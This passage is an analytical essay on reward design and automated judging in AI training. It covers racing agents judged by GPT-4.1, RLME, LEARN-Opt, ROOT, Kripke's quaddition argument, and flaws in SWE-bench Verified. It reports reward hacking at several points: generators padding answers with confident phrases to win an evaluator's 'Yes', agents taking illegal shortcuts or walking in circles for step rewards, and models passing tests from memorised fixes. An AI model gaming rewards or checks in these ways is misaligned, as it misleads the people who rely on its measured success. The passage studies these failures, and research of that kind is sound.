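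In each round, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, a filter discards five, and the system trains one agent on each of the other five. GPT-4.1, which can process images, then compares every pair of agents, ten pairs in all. Its input for each agent is a recording of the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, at ten frames per second, with the game's data for every frame. This is too much to process at once, so the system cuts the recordings into 15-second clips, and GPT-4.1 describes the two agents' clips side by side. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better agent, with no option of a tie. Its choice is based only on these descriptions, so a foul that they leave out cannot affect the result.

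The system ranks the five agents with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a strength b such that

P(i beats j) = e^(b_i) / (e^(b_i) + e^(b_j))

and chooses the strengths that best fit the results. Elo's expected result has the same form, but Elo updates its scores after each comparison, while Bradley-Terry fits all the comparisons together. Here, where every pair meets exactly once, the ranking is the same as one obtained by counting wins.

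One of the researchers then watches a video of the top agent and writes comments on it. The next prompt gives GPT-4o these comments, which are one person's opinion, as "ground truth" feedback, along with the winning reward and its training figures. After four rounds, the researchers take the last winning reward and train a new agent on it for five times as long.

The filter probably contributed little. It scores a new reward by how well it fits the earlier comparisons,

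alignment = (agreements − disagreements) / total comparisons

but the team found that it needs about 100 comparisons before it is comfortably better than guessing, and no run collected more than 40.

#### Where the limits came from

The team still needed a measure of sportsmanship to evaluate the finished agents, so they used the time an agent spends in contact with other cars and the time it spends off the legal track. Each agent started from last place in 100 four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, and the team scored the middle half of the results.

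The researchers took their limits on contact time and off-track time from GT Sophy, an earlier agent that had beaten top human players and was trained on a reward that experts had designed by hand. The team trained five copies of GT Sophy and set each limit to the longest time among the five. An agent was valid if it stayed within both limits and otherwise counted as finishing last.

| Set-up | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
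|---|---|---|
| Model compares agents, person comments on the winner | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, person comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model compares agents, model comments on the winner | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference between 10 and 3 is unlikely to be luck, since a gap that large would appear about three times in a thousand if the two set-ups were equally good. The difference between 10 and 8 could easily be luck. So the person's comments seem to have done more to keep the agents within the limits than the model's comparisons did, although the comparisons may have helped the agents race faster.

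The comparison between human and model feedback was not quite fair. The prompt told the model to stay objective and not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad, while the person was free to say that an agent drove too aggressively. A model allowed to criticise might have done better than 3 out of 10.

The limits also bring GT Sophy's hand-designed reward back into an experiment that was meant to do without one. That reward penalises collisions and leaving the track, so GT Sophy's record on both partly reflects what its designers chose to penalise. The team acknowledges that the limits favour GT Sophy, whose five agents pass by definition. The limits are also cruder than the reward, which includes a term meant to identify who caused a collision. Contact time counts equally against both drivers, regardless of who was at fault. An agent that blocks opponents unfairly without touching them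 would pass.

Still, the limits are a useful outside check because they do not derive from the model judge or the person's comments. They identified seven bad agents in the set-up without human feedback, even though the model judge had picked a winner in every round. Some of those agents may have gone wrong only in the longer final training, which the judge did not evaluate.

The team also asked for two behaviours that nobody had tried to train in the game before: racing in reverse, and drifting as much as possible. They could not use GT Sophy to set limits for these. People watched the results and found that one run of each was enough to get the desired behaviour, but the researchers say they cannot comment on how close to optimal the behaviour was.

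### What agreement with people measures

To test the model judge, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to label 20 to 30 pairs of agents each, without knowing which agent was which. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The model's labels matched the people's 74.14% of the time, and the people's labels matched one another's 78.54% of the time.

The people watched only videos, while the model got most of its information from the game's data. It agreed with people 71.48% of the time when given only the data and 62.96% when given only video. This slightly strengthens the case for using the model as an independent check, because a judge that works from recorded positions and speeds will probably miss different things than a person watching video.

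Ma's team says that the human rate can be seen as an upper bound for the model. It doesn't have to be. Suppose that each pair has a better agent, and that each person picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.7854, which gives a ≈ 0.88

A judge that always picked the better agent would agree with these people 88% of the time, well above 78.54%. By the same reasoning, a model that agrees with them 74.14% of the time picks the better agent about 82% of the time. The model seems slightly less reliable than a member of the panel, which is good for a judge that can compare agents continuously.

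But "right" in this calculation means the answer people would give if their individual mistakes averaged out. Mistakes they all share remain, and they raise the rate of agreement. Some agents in these experiments gained time by taking illegal shortcuts. If a shortcut was hard to spot on video, everyone might prefer the agent that cheated because it was faster, and a model that made the same choice would score well.

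The ten labellers read the same vague sentence as the model and had to apply their own ideas of sportsmanship. Their agreement shows how often two readings of the sentence favour the same agent. The person who commissioned the agent may have had a third reading, or may not have settled on one, since people's wishes can change as they see results. Inferring the commissioner's intent from this agreement requires assuming that the labellers want roughly what the commissioner wants and that the videos show what matters. Both assumptions are plausible for a popular racing game with well-known rules, but the 74% figure does not test either.

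Agreement on ordinary examples may also be weak evidence of agreement on examples that training has optimised to score well with the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how trained models exploit model judges, lists six judges that were right about 93% to 99% of the time on 1,000 answers from the model they would be used to train. Even the best judge was wrong about 12 times in 1,000. If those 12 answers share a feature that the model can learn to produce, training will favour it.

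### Training against a model judge

In the *Gran Turismo* system, the model judge gave at most 40 verdicts per run and compared only agents that had already trained on something else. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, put the judge inside the training loop. Their method, RLME, has no reward code at all. One language model, the generator, writes six solutions to a problem. Another, the evaluator, reads each one and answers a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes". With several evaluators and several questions it becomes

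r = Σ_j v_j Σ_k w_k log p_jk

where p_jk is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired answer to question k, and people set the weights v and w in advance. Training makes the generator more likely to write solutions that score above the average of their group of six.

The first test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both generated the solutions and evaluated them. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% after a short period of training. Some of the rise may have come from learning the format, since a script counted a solution as correct only if its answer appeared in a box. Even so, the results almost exactly matched those of a run that used the true answers as its reward. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the method works because checking a solution is easier than finding one.

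When they let the training run far longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and had little connection to the problem. They were full of empty assurances that the answer had to be right because it was "the only logical conclusion", or they repeated the final answer many times. The researchers attributed this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes that also appears when people answer surveys.

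*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple account of how this can happen. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are really wrong. Ignoring right answers that the judge rejects, the share of correct answers is

correct = p × (1 − q)

Suppose p, the share of answers the judge accepts, rises from 60% to 95%, while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 10% to 60%. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 54% to 38%. In the paper's simulations, accuracy fell throughout training when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and rose throughout when only a tenth were. The paper also constructs three different accounts of which answers are correct, all consistent with the same training record, so nothing the judge recorded could show which account was true.

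Rentschler and Roberts could see the collapse only because GSM8K has an answer key, which they used to measure accuracy. Judging by the reward alone, the run was still improving. They note that stopping early would avoid the damage, but they relied on measured accuracy to decide when to stop.

#### More judges, or a little truth

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers, which might have compensated for a weakness peculiar to one evaluator. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy then collapsed in the same way because the generator had found a style that most of the panel endorsed. The four evaluators shared an error despite their separate training, much as several people would if they watched the grasping hand through one camera.

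Results were much better when the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answer to a small fraction of the training problems, in the same prompt that asked whether the solution was correct. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable however long training ran, and with answers to 1% it fell only slightly.

It is surprising that known answers to only 1% of the problems are enough. Rentschler and Roberts say that these answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for an honest solution, and 0.99 for a wrong one padded with reassuring phrases. The padded solution gains log(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04. On the one problem in a hundred where the evaluator has the answer, suppose the probability for the padded solution drops to 0.001. There it loses log(0.95/0.001), or about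 6.9, which averages 0.07 per problem. The generator cannot distinguish the problems that come with answers, so honest solutions get a higher reward on average. If the reward were the plain probability, the rare loss would average only 0.01 per problem, and padded solutions would get the higher reward.

The true answers meet the conditions for independent grounding: they bear on what people wanted, which was correct arithmetic, they do not come from the evaluator, and they do not share its bias toward confident phrases. But arithmetic has correct answers, and no one has a comparable list for sportsmanship to insert into one prompt in a hundred. A few verdicts from careful experts might serve a similar purpose.

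#### What a judge can add to an answer key

RLME could also train models to work a problem out instead of arguing for an answer they had been given, which the answer key could not. In another experiment, the generator saw the true answer next to each problem during training and a random wrong answer in its place during testing. Models trained on the answer key argued for the wrong answer, and so did models trained with the question "Is the answer correct?" Rentschler and Roberts then changed the question to ask whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one. Models trained on that question got more than 80% of the tampered problems right.

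In a further experiment, Rentschler and Roberts started with a reward for exact matches with known answers and added a judgement of whether the text supplied with the question supported the answer. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate benchmark where the text contradicts common knowledge and the model should follow the text. But average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.0% on held-out questions like those used in training. Plain-language questions can therefore assess parts of the intended behaviour that an answer key misses, and the researchers recommend using the two together.

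### The same answer, a different verdict

A judge's verdict can change even when the thing it judges stays the same. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) studied judges that see both an answer and the conversation that produced it. This is common when several AI agents discuss a problem and a model then rates the result.

In one experiment, a language model answered a question, saw the opinions of six invented, named people, and answered again. The six opinions were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Model judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, once without seeing the opinions and once with them. Both ratings were of the same answer, so any systematic difference between them had to come from the judge. The experiment used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Four small open-weight models served as judges on all three, and GPT-4o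 and GPT-5.4-mini on one.

The opinions affected the answers first. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models' average support for a particular wrong claim rose from 14.2% when they saw no opinions to 32.6% when all six people endorsed it. Six correct opinions reduced it only from 14.2% to 9.0%.

Then they affected the judges, but not all in the same direction. On the same benchmark, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and both GPT models did the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed on that benchmark, but followed the same pattern as Mistral-7B's on the other two. An experimenter measuring how much an AI agent is harmed by being around people who are wrong could therefore get a larger or smaller effect by choosing a different judge.

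An unsure judge might reasonably change its rating when six people agree on which answer is right, because their agreement is some evidence. Guerra and colleagues also point out that their measure of the shift does not record whether the answer agreed with the six people, so it cannot show that any judge was following their opinion. But if the opinions were simply helpful, we would expect the judges' ratings to shift in the same direction. Guerra and colleagues warn that when such ratings serve as rewards, the trained system may pick up the judge's sensitivity to its surroundings.

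The four open-weight judges also disagreed a good deal when they were given only the answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These models are small by late-2026 standards, and stronger judges may well agree more.

Finally, the researchers gave the open-weight judges answers taken from the benchmarks, half known to be right and half known to be wrong. The right answers averaged 3.91 out of 5 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the share of right answers that received a 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%. The judges were much better at comparing an answer with a key than at recognising a right answer without one, and people most need a judge when they have no key.

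## The task prompt as the source of the metric

Writing a fitness metric and consulting a judge both take work, but people who want a system trained have usually described the task in a sentence or two. If a language model could derive the metric from that description, they would only need to supply the task prompt. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a system built to do this.

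### How LEARN-Opt writes its own metric

LEARN-Opt starts from two texts, an objective and a system description. The objective is a sentence such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible". The system description covers the robot, what each observation and action means, and when an episode ends. A language model uses both texts to write eight candidate rewards. LEARN-Opt trains a policy with each reward and records what the policy does in a table with labelled columns.

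The model then takes on two more roles. As the planner, it reasons step by step about how a well-trained robot would behave and proposes a way to measure this. As the coder, it turns the proposal into Python, runs the code on the recorded data, and writes another function that ranks the candidates by the results. The two functions together make an analyser. LEARN-Opt repeats the process until it has a council of three analysers. Each analyser votes for the candidate it ranks highest, and the majority decides. As in Eureka, the model then revises the winning reward. LEARN-Opt generates eight variations in each of five rounds. The council and its metrics stay the same throughout.

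Voting helps if the analysers make different mistakes. Suppose that each picks the right candidate 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three pick it is

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

The same model generates all three analysers from the same task description, so they can share an error. If all three measure running by speed, the council will unanimously approve a policy that moves by squat jumping instead of running.

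### What people still supply

The system descriptions give the goal as well as the variables. The one for balancing a pole gives the goal as keeping the pole upright, which it defines as an angle of zero. The one for opening a cabinet drawer defines success as moving the joint past 0.35, the position at which the drawer counts as open. Cardenoso and Caarls used the same zero angle and 0.35 in their own metrics for evaluating the final results, so for these two tasks the descriptions had already given the model most of what it needed to write a metric.

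The two researchers adapted the descriptions from public documentation and the simulator's source code. LEARN-Opt can do without the source code partly because the researchers had already read it to write the descriptions.

People make mistakes in task descriptions. The humanoid's description says it has 36 observations, but it has 75; 36 is the ant's number. This probably did no harm, because the description also lists the observations one by one. But if someone had mistyped the drawer's threshold, the rewards and the metrics would both have contained the error. Such an error would be harder to notice than the ones in Eureka's door descriptions, which contradict their metrics, because a metric derived from a wrong description would agree with it.

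### The average run and the best of ten

Cardenoso and Caarls tested five tasks with GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. They ran the whole search ten times per task, and did the same with Eureka. Each run's final reward then trained new policies from four random seeds that the search had not used:

| Task and measure | Default reward | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best run |
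|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: squared error in angle, × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 4.52 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
| Drawer: share of steps with it open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

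The average runs of LEARN-Opt and Eureka both did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. The paper also reports this for the seed used in the search, but its own figures show LEARN-Opt's average tied with the default on the drawer task, at 0.36. LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default on four of the five tasks. The claim that LEARN-Opt performs as well as Eureka or better rests mainly on these best runs.

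The "best" run is the one that scored highest on the human-written metrics in the table. Someone without a metric would have ten rewards for the ant and no tested way to tell the one that reached 8.07 from those that pulled the average down to 5.30. Picking one at random would on average score 5.30, which is worse than the default. A vote by the analysers from all ten runs might do better, but the comparison doesn't include one.

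The experiment supports a narrower claim. Within a single run, model-written metrics guided LEARN-Opt's search roughly as well as human-written ones guided Eureka's. The two systems received different information, which limits even this comparison. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure on the drawer task to a gap between the objective and the source code in its prompt.

The paper also tests LEARN-Opt with the human-written metrics in place of the council and everything else unchanged. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Results for the humanoid and the drawer hardly changed, and those for the pole got worse, going from 5.59 to 6.88. The human metrics helped a lot on two tasks, even though the model had read descriptions of both tasks.

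Human-written metrics also influenced the council's design. The researchers compared its choices with those of their own metrics on 150 sets of candidates, repeating this for three of the five tasks. They settled on three analysers with one measurement each. Giving each analyser more measurements made it agree with the human metrics less often.

### When the goal is clear and the reward is still wrong

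A model can understand a goal perfectly well and still write a bad reward for it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write rewards from descriptions of 13 simulated tasks. In most of them, an agent moves around a grid and normally gets a reward only at the end. In DoorKey, for example, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. These are the success rates for four of the tasks, averaged over ten seeds:

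| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

One of the model's rewards for DoorKey gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The model interpreted the goal correctly but didn't account for how small rewards add up. Most of the people who designed rewards for Booth's grid problem made the same mistake.

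Other rewards misused the simulator, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt documented every action and field, so they seem to have come from missing information.

To get the revised rewards, the researchers did a short training run and showed the model its old code, the results and any warnings. One warning appears when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. This check is possible because the simulator reports success separately from the reward. If the reward were the only record, an agent that earned it by walking in circles would seem to be making progress. A metric that a model wrote from the prompt could replace the simulator's success report, as long as it counted goals reached and not steps taken.

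Much of the improvement came from a longer prompt. When the model got only the numbers and a request to do better, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, with no warnings about the particular reward, raised this to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang's team also tested three models on both tasks with the full documentation and the list already in the first prompt, and none of the six differences between first attempts and revisions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So people were still improving the specification by telling the model how rewards tend to go wrong.

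More text did not always help, though. In a separate test on KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 55.2% of the time when the prompt and the reward code included plain-language reports of events, and 86.8% of the time without them. Each condition had only five runs, and results on this task vary a lot.

### Behaviour that is easier to recognise than to describe

A simulator can report that an agent has reached its goal, but it has no built-in test for crawling like a crab. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, tried to produce behaviour of this kind from a user's description. They define the gap between a trained policy and the user's intention as

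Δ(r; T) = E[d(τ, T)]

where r is the reward, T is the task as described, τ is a recording of what the trained policy does, and d is how far the recording departs from what the user intended. They call d "an implicit human criterion", and their search never evaluates it.

ROOT uses models in place of a ground-truth metric. A language model first expands the user's one-sentence prompt into a longer specification, which lists the relevant physical signals and the ways the behaviour might go wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then writes the rewards, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compares video of each trained policy, taken from several angles, with the specification. ROOT keeps every attempt in a tree, so the search can return to an earlier reward when a later change makes the results worse.

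On seven tasks, a panel of three other video models gave ROOT's policies an average of 4.14 out of 5 for posture and coordination, against 3.56 for the strongest of five rival methods. People compared videos for three of the tasks and preferred ROOT in 51–63% of the pairs where they had a preference. This human result is modest, because 51% is close to chance and the figures pool all the rivals, including the weak ones.

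The researchers also wrote tests based on when the robot's feet touch the ground, and these gave a different ranking. Text2Reward, an earlier system that writes reward code from text, outscored ROOT on crab-crawling (65.2% to 47.7%), and LAPP, which learns from a language model's preferences, outscored it on creeping like a spider (54.4% to 35.5%). People still preferred ROOT to the pooled rivals on both tasks. On trotting, the video models gave LAPP's robot dog 3.94 out of 5, although its coded score was zero. The coded score multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero.

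The user's prompt may not settle which metric is right. The crab prompt mentions moving sideways with "coordinated leg movements" and a low, stable body. The test requires the legs on each side to move together, which is the researchers' reading of "coordinated", so a robot could follow the prompt and still fail the test. The trotting prompt, by contrast, names the pairs of legs that should move together, so the user has already specified much of the metric.

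The task description alone did not guide the search well. The model had the same description throughout, but the average rating on three tasks fell from 3.98 to 2.80 when the researchers removed the record of earlier attempts, and to 1.84 when they also removed the comments on the videos.

### One instruction, many continuations

In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a general doubt about whether explanations can remove ambiguity, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. The doubt applies to expanding a short prompt into a longer one, even though this seems a sensible way to make the prompt unambiguous. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, sets out the argument and the replies.

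Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant another function, quaddition:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, the answer that fits their past meaning is 5. Every sum they have done fits both functions. They might reply that they learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together. But the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too, since "count" could have meant something that changes for heaps of 57 or more. Any interpretation they give is another instruction that can be misread in the same way.

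How the person would answer other sums does not help much, because no one can answer infinitely many and people make mistakes. If meaning were just what people are disposed to say, someone who always forgot to carry would be correctly computing a function of their own. Kripke's sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind. On the usual reading, the sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what they meant, not merely that the fact is hard to discover.

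One of ROOT's prompts for a simulated two-legged cheetah is "Run forward as fast as possible", and LEARN-Opt's objective for the humanoid is almost the same. ROOT scored the cheetah by multiplying its average forward velocity by its survival, while LEARN-Opt scored the humanoid by average forward velocity alone. These metrics can rank the same robots differently. If one robot runs at 8 metres per second but falls halfway through, and another runs at 5 metres per second to the end, they score 8 and 5 on average velocity, provided the average covers only the time a robot stays up. Multiplied by survival, their scores are 4 and 5. The video models rated posture and coordination instead, and gave the same 4.33 to cheetahs from four methods whose speed scores ranged from 3.42 to 6.99.

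More words would rule out some of these readings but not all. If the prompt requires both feet to leave the ground, hopping on one leg still passes. If it requires the legs to alternate, a duck walk still passes. Writing the metric as code settles which behaviour gets a high score, because a computer executes a formula in only one way, but the formula may still be the wrong reading of the prompt.

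Kripke himself calls the sceptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild", and nobody needs to worry that a model will start taking "run" to mean "crawl" at some later date. But training searches well beyond familiar cases. A simulated body can move in ways no runner ever has, and people have never had to decide whether those movements count as running, just as the person in Kripke's example has never added numbers above 57.

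### How far a model shares human practice

People mostly agree on how to apply a rule. According to the philosopher John McDowell, Wittgenstein rejects the sceptic's assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Training brings people into a practice, and they apply the rule without consulting another one. Alexander Miller, who develops this view, adds that the training works because human beings share what Wittgenstein called a form of life.

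David Lewis argued that adding is a more eligible thing to intend than quadding because it is a more natural function. Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. In reward design, the difficulty is more practical, because the simplest formula for running in a simulator is forward velocity, and that formula led to the squat jump.

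If practice fixes meaning, a model has to share the practice to read a prompt correctly. A language model has learned from an enormous written record of how people use words, and its developers have usually trained it further by correcting its answers. Kripke suggests that we count someone as meaning addition when enough of their answers agree with the community's. We can test a model in a similar way, and it may do well. When GPT-4.1 chose between racing agents, it agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

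GPT-4 penalised a humanoid runner for having both feet off the ground, a mistake that someone who has run would be unlikely to make. Text about running is mostly written for people who have seen it, so it leaves out a great deal. Claudine Verheggen, building on the work of Donald Davidson, argues that standards of correctness require interaction with another person and with a shared world. A model that writes a metric from a prompt and never sees the result has neither kind of interaction during the search. ROOT's videos give the model some access to the world, though only a simulated one, and a person's comments on the robot provide interaction with another person.

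Sharing the practice would still establish only what the prompt's words mean, and the person who wrote them may have wanted something more specific than that, as with the vague *Gran Turismo* instruction.

### Intent before and after the results

The person who writes the task prompt may not yet know their own criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied people building automatic checks for the outputs of language models. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered those criteria by grading, so the criteria changed as they went. Shankar's team call this criteria drift. Participants had little confidence that the checks matched their grades, mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

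People may have had a criterion all along and not thought to mention it, as with hopping on one foot. They may also have had no view until they saw an output, or the output may have changed their minds. A prompt written in advance could have captured their whole intention only if they already had all their criteria.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added and refined criteria after seeing outputs. The paper suggests they may have been reacting to those particular outputs rather than revealing what they wanted in general. Some of the participants' earlier themes came up less often during the review, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. For example, someone who has just watched five squat jumps might write a long comment about posture and forget to mention speed.

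Standards also change over longer periods. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected human ratings of research ideas in two waves and tuned an automatic evaluator to the first. It included control ideas to distinguish improvement in the ideas from changes in the raters' standards. Those standards shifted between the waves, so an apparent improvement measured against the old ratings might not be real.

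*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of language models that had not changed. For 17 of 18 models, voters became more likely over time to judge that both answers were bad. The average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month, or about 17 points over a year. Subtracting the trend in pairs that did not include a given model reduced the average rise to 0.19 points, so nearly all of the change was shared across models. Tracking each model's approval separately would have made almost all of them appear to be getting worse.

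Some philosophers would not treat such changes as errors. George Wilson argues that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". Crispin Wright holds that what a person intends depends on that person's own best judgement about it. On either view, a user who rejects a squat jump may be helping to settle what "run" meant in the prompt. The word "best" matters in Wright's account because people can be fooled. For example, people approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, though they had not intended a fake grasp.

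*RubricCraft* (2026) looks for open questions early by collecting several attempts at the same task and checking for important differences that no written criterion addresses. If two robots ran at the same speed, one upright and one squatting, the comparison would show that a criterion for posture was missing. Someone would still have to decide which posture was right, and the comparison would not reveal the gap if every robot squatted.

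### Instructions as evidence of intent

Language model developers face the same difficulty with the principles they write for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgement where instructions run out. Within limits that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that.

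A signal is evidence, and evidence can be weak. Suppose that nine out of ten people who want a running robot care about its gait, and the tenth wants speed by any means. All ten might write "run forward as fast as possible". Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading the prompt:

odds after = odds before × P(prompt | gait matters) / P(prompt | only speed matters)

If both kinds of user are equally likely to write that sentence, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The prompt is good evidence that the user wants a fast runner, but it is no evidence about whether they care about gait. A metric that measures only speed would be wrong for most of these users. If a user who cares about gait is 20 times as likely as one who doesn't to complain after watching a squat jump, such a complaint raises the odds to 180 to 1.

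Under this approach, a metric derived from a prompt is a guess about what the user wants, and later evidence should be able to change it. LEARN-Opt fixes its metrics in the first round, with no further input from the user. In ROOT, comments on the videos change the rewards, but they come from a model that compares the robot's behavior with an expanded version of the same prompt. If the expanded prompt misstates what the user wants, the comments will tend to repeat the mistake.

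Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no specification of values can by itself keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. A principle such as "be helpful and harmless" names two values that can conflict, and the system still has to decide which takes priority in each case. Further principles about how to resolve conflicts would be open to the same dispute, and the system would still have to apply any updated text to individual cases. Spizzirri accepts, however, that methods based on written principles have great practical value.

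The argument convincingly rebuts the idea that a text could settle every case in advance. It is weaker if the text is only evidence, because an instruction can rule out most of the wrong behaviours without identifying a single right one. People also act on conflicting principles, and we do not usually conclude that they have no values. But when a model uses judgement in cases its instructions don't cover, that judgement also comes from training, and something had to determine which judgements to reward.

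## Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, a program can decide which outputs to reward. It can compare an answer with a stored one, run software to see what it does, or check every step of a formal proof. Training that uses such a program as its reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The language model makes several attempts at a problem, the program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that passes and 0 to the rest, and training makes the passing attempts more likely.

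A common version compares each attempt with the average of its group. If k of n attempts pass, then

advantage of a pass = 1 − k/n

advantage of a failure = −k/n

If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the program accepts a wrong attempt, training reinforces it as much as a right one, and when the program rejects a right attempt, training makes that attempt less likely.

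Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers are the strongest candidates for an independent source of ground truth, because they do not derive from the model under training and confident phrasing does not affect them. A few true answers were enough to stabilise training that used a model as the judge. How much of the intended behaviour each check covers remains uncertain.

### Matching a stored answer

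The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key. A pass means that the two match, so the answer is right if the key is.

An answer key doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. It scores 60% + 40%/4 = 70% on average, so about one in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess, and training rewards those too. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, a guess is rarely right, but flawed reasoning can still lead to the right number.

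This is fine for someone who wants only the number, but a student who wants to learn the method won't find it in the key. Most tasks also have too many acceptable outputs to store; two programmers who fix the same bug, for example, will rarely write identical code.

### Running software tests

A software test runs the program and checks what it does, so it can accept many different solutions. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue report and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests that will check its change. The change passes if certain tests that failed before now succeed and other tests that succeeded before still do.

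A pass shows that the software gave the results the tests required on the inputs they used. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, published in 2024, goes further, saying that if the failing tests now pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". It also acknowledges that many of the original tests were too specific. To remove problems with bad tests, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of programming ability.

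In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution could lack.
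- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

One problem was to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the request, so they would crash on a working solution that used a different name. Another problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

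OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no honest solution could pass any of those, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes the possibility that the project might have added such a parameter in a later version. OpenAI then tested three models from three companies and got each to reproduce specific details of some problems or their official fixes. A model could therefore pass from memory where a capable programmer who had never seen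 the fix would fail.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

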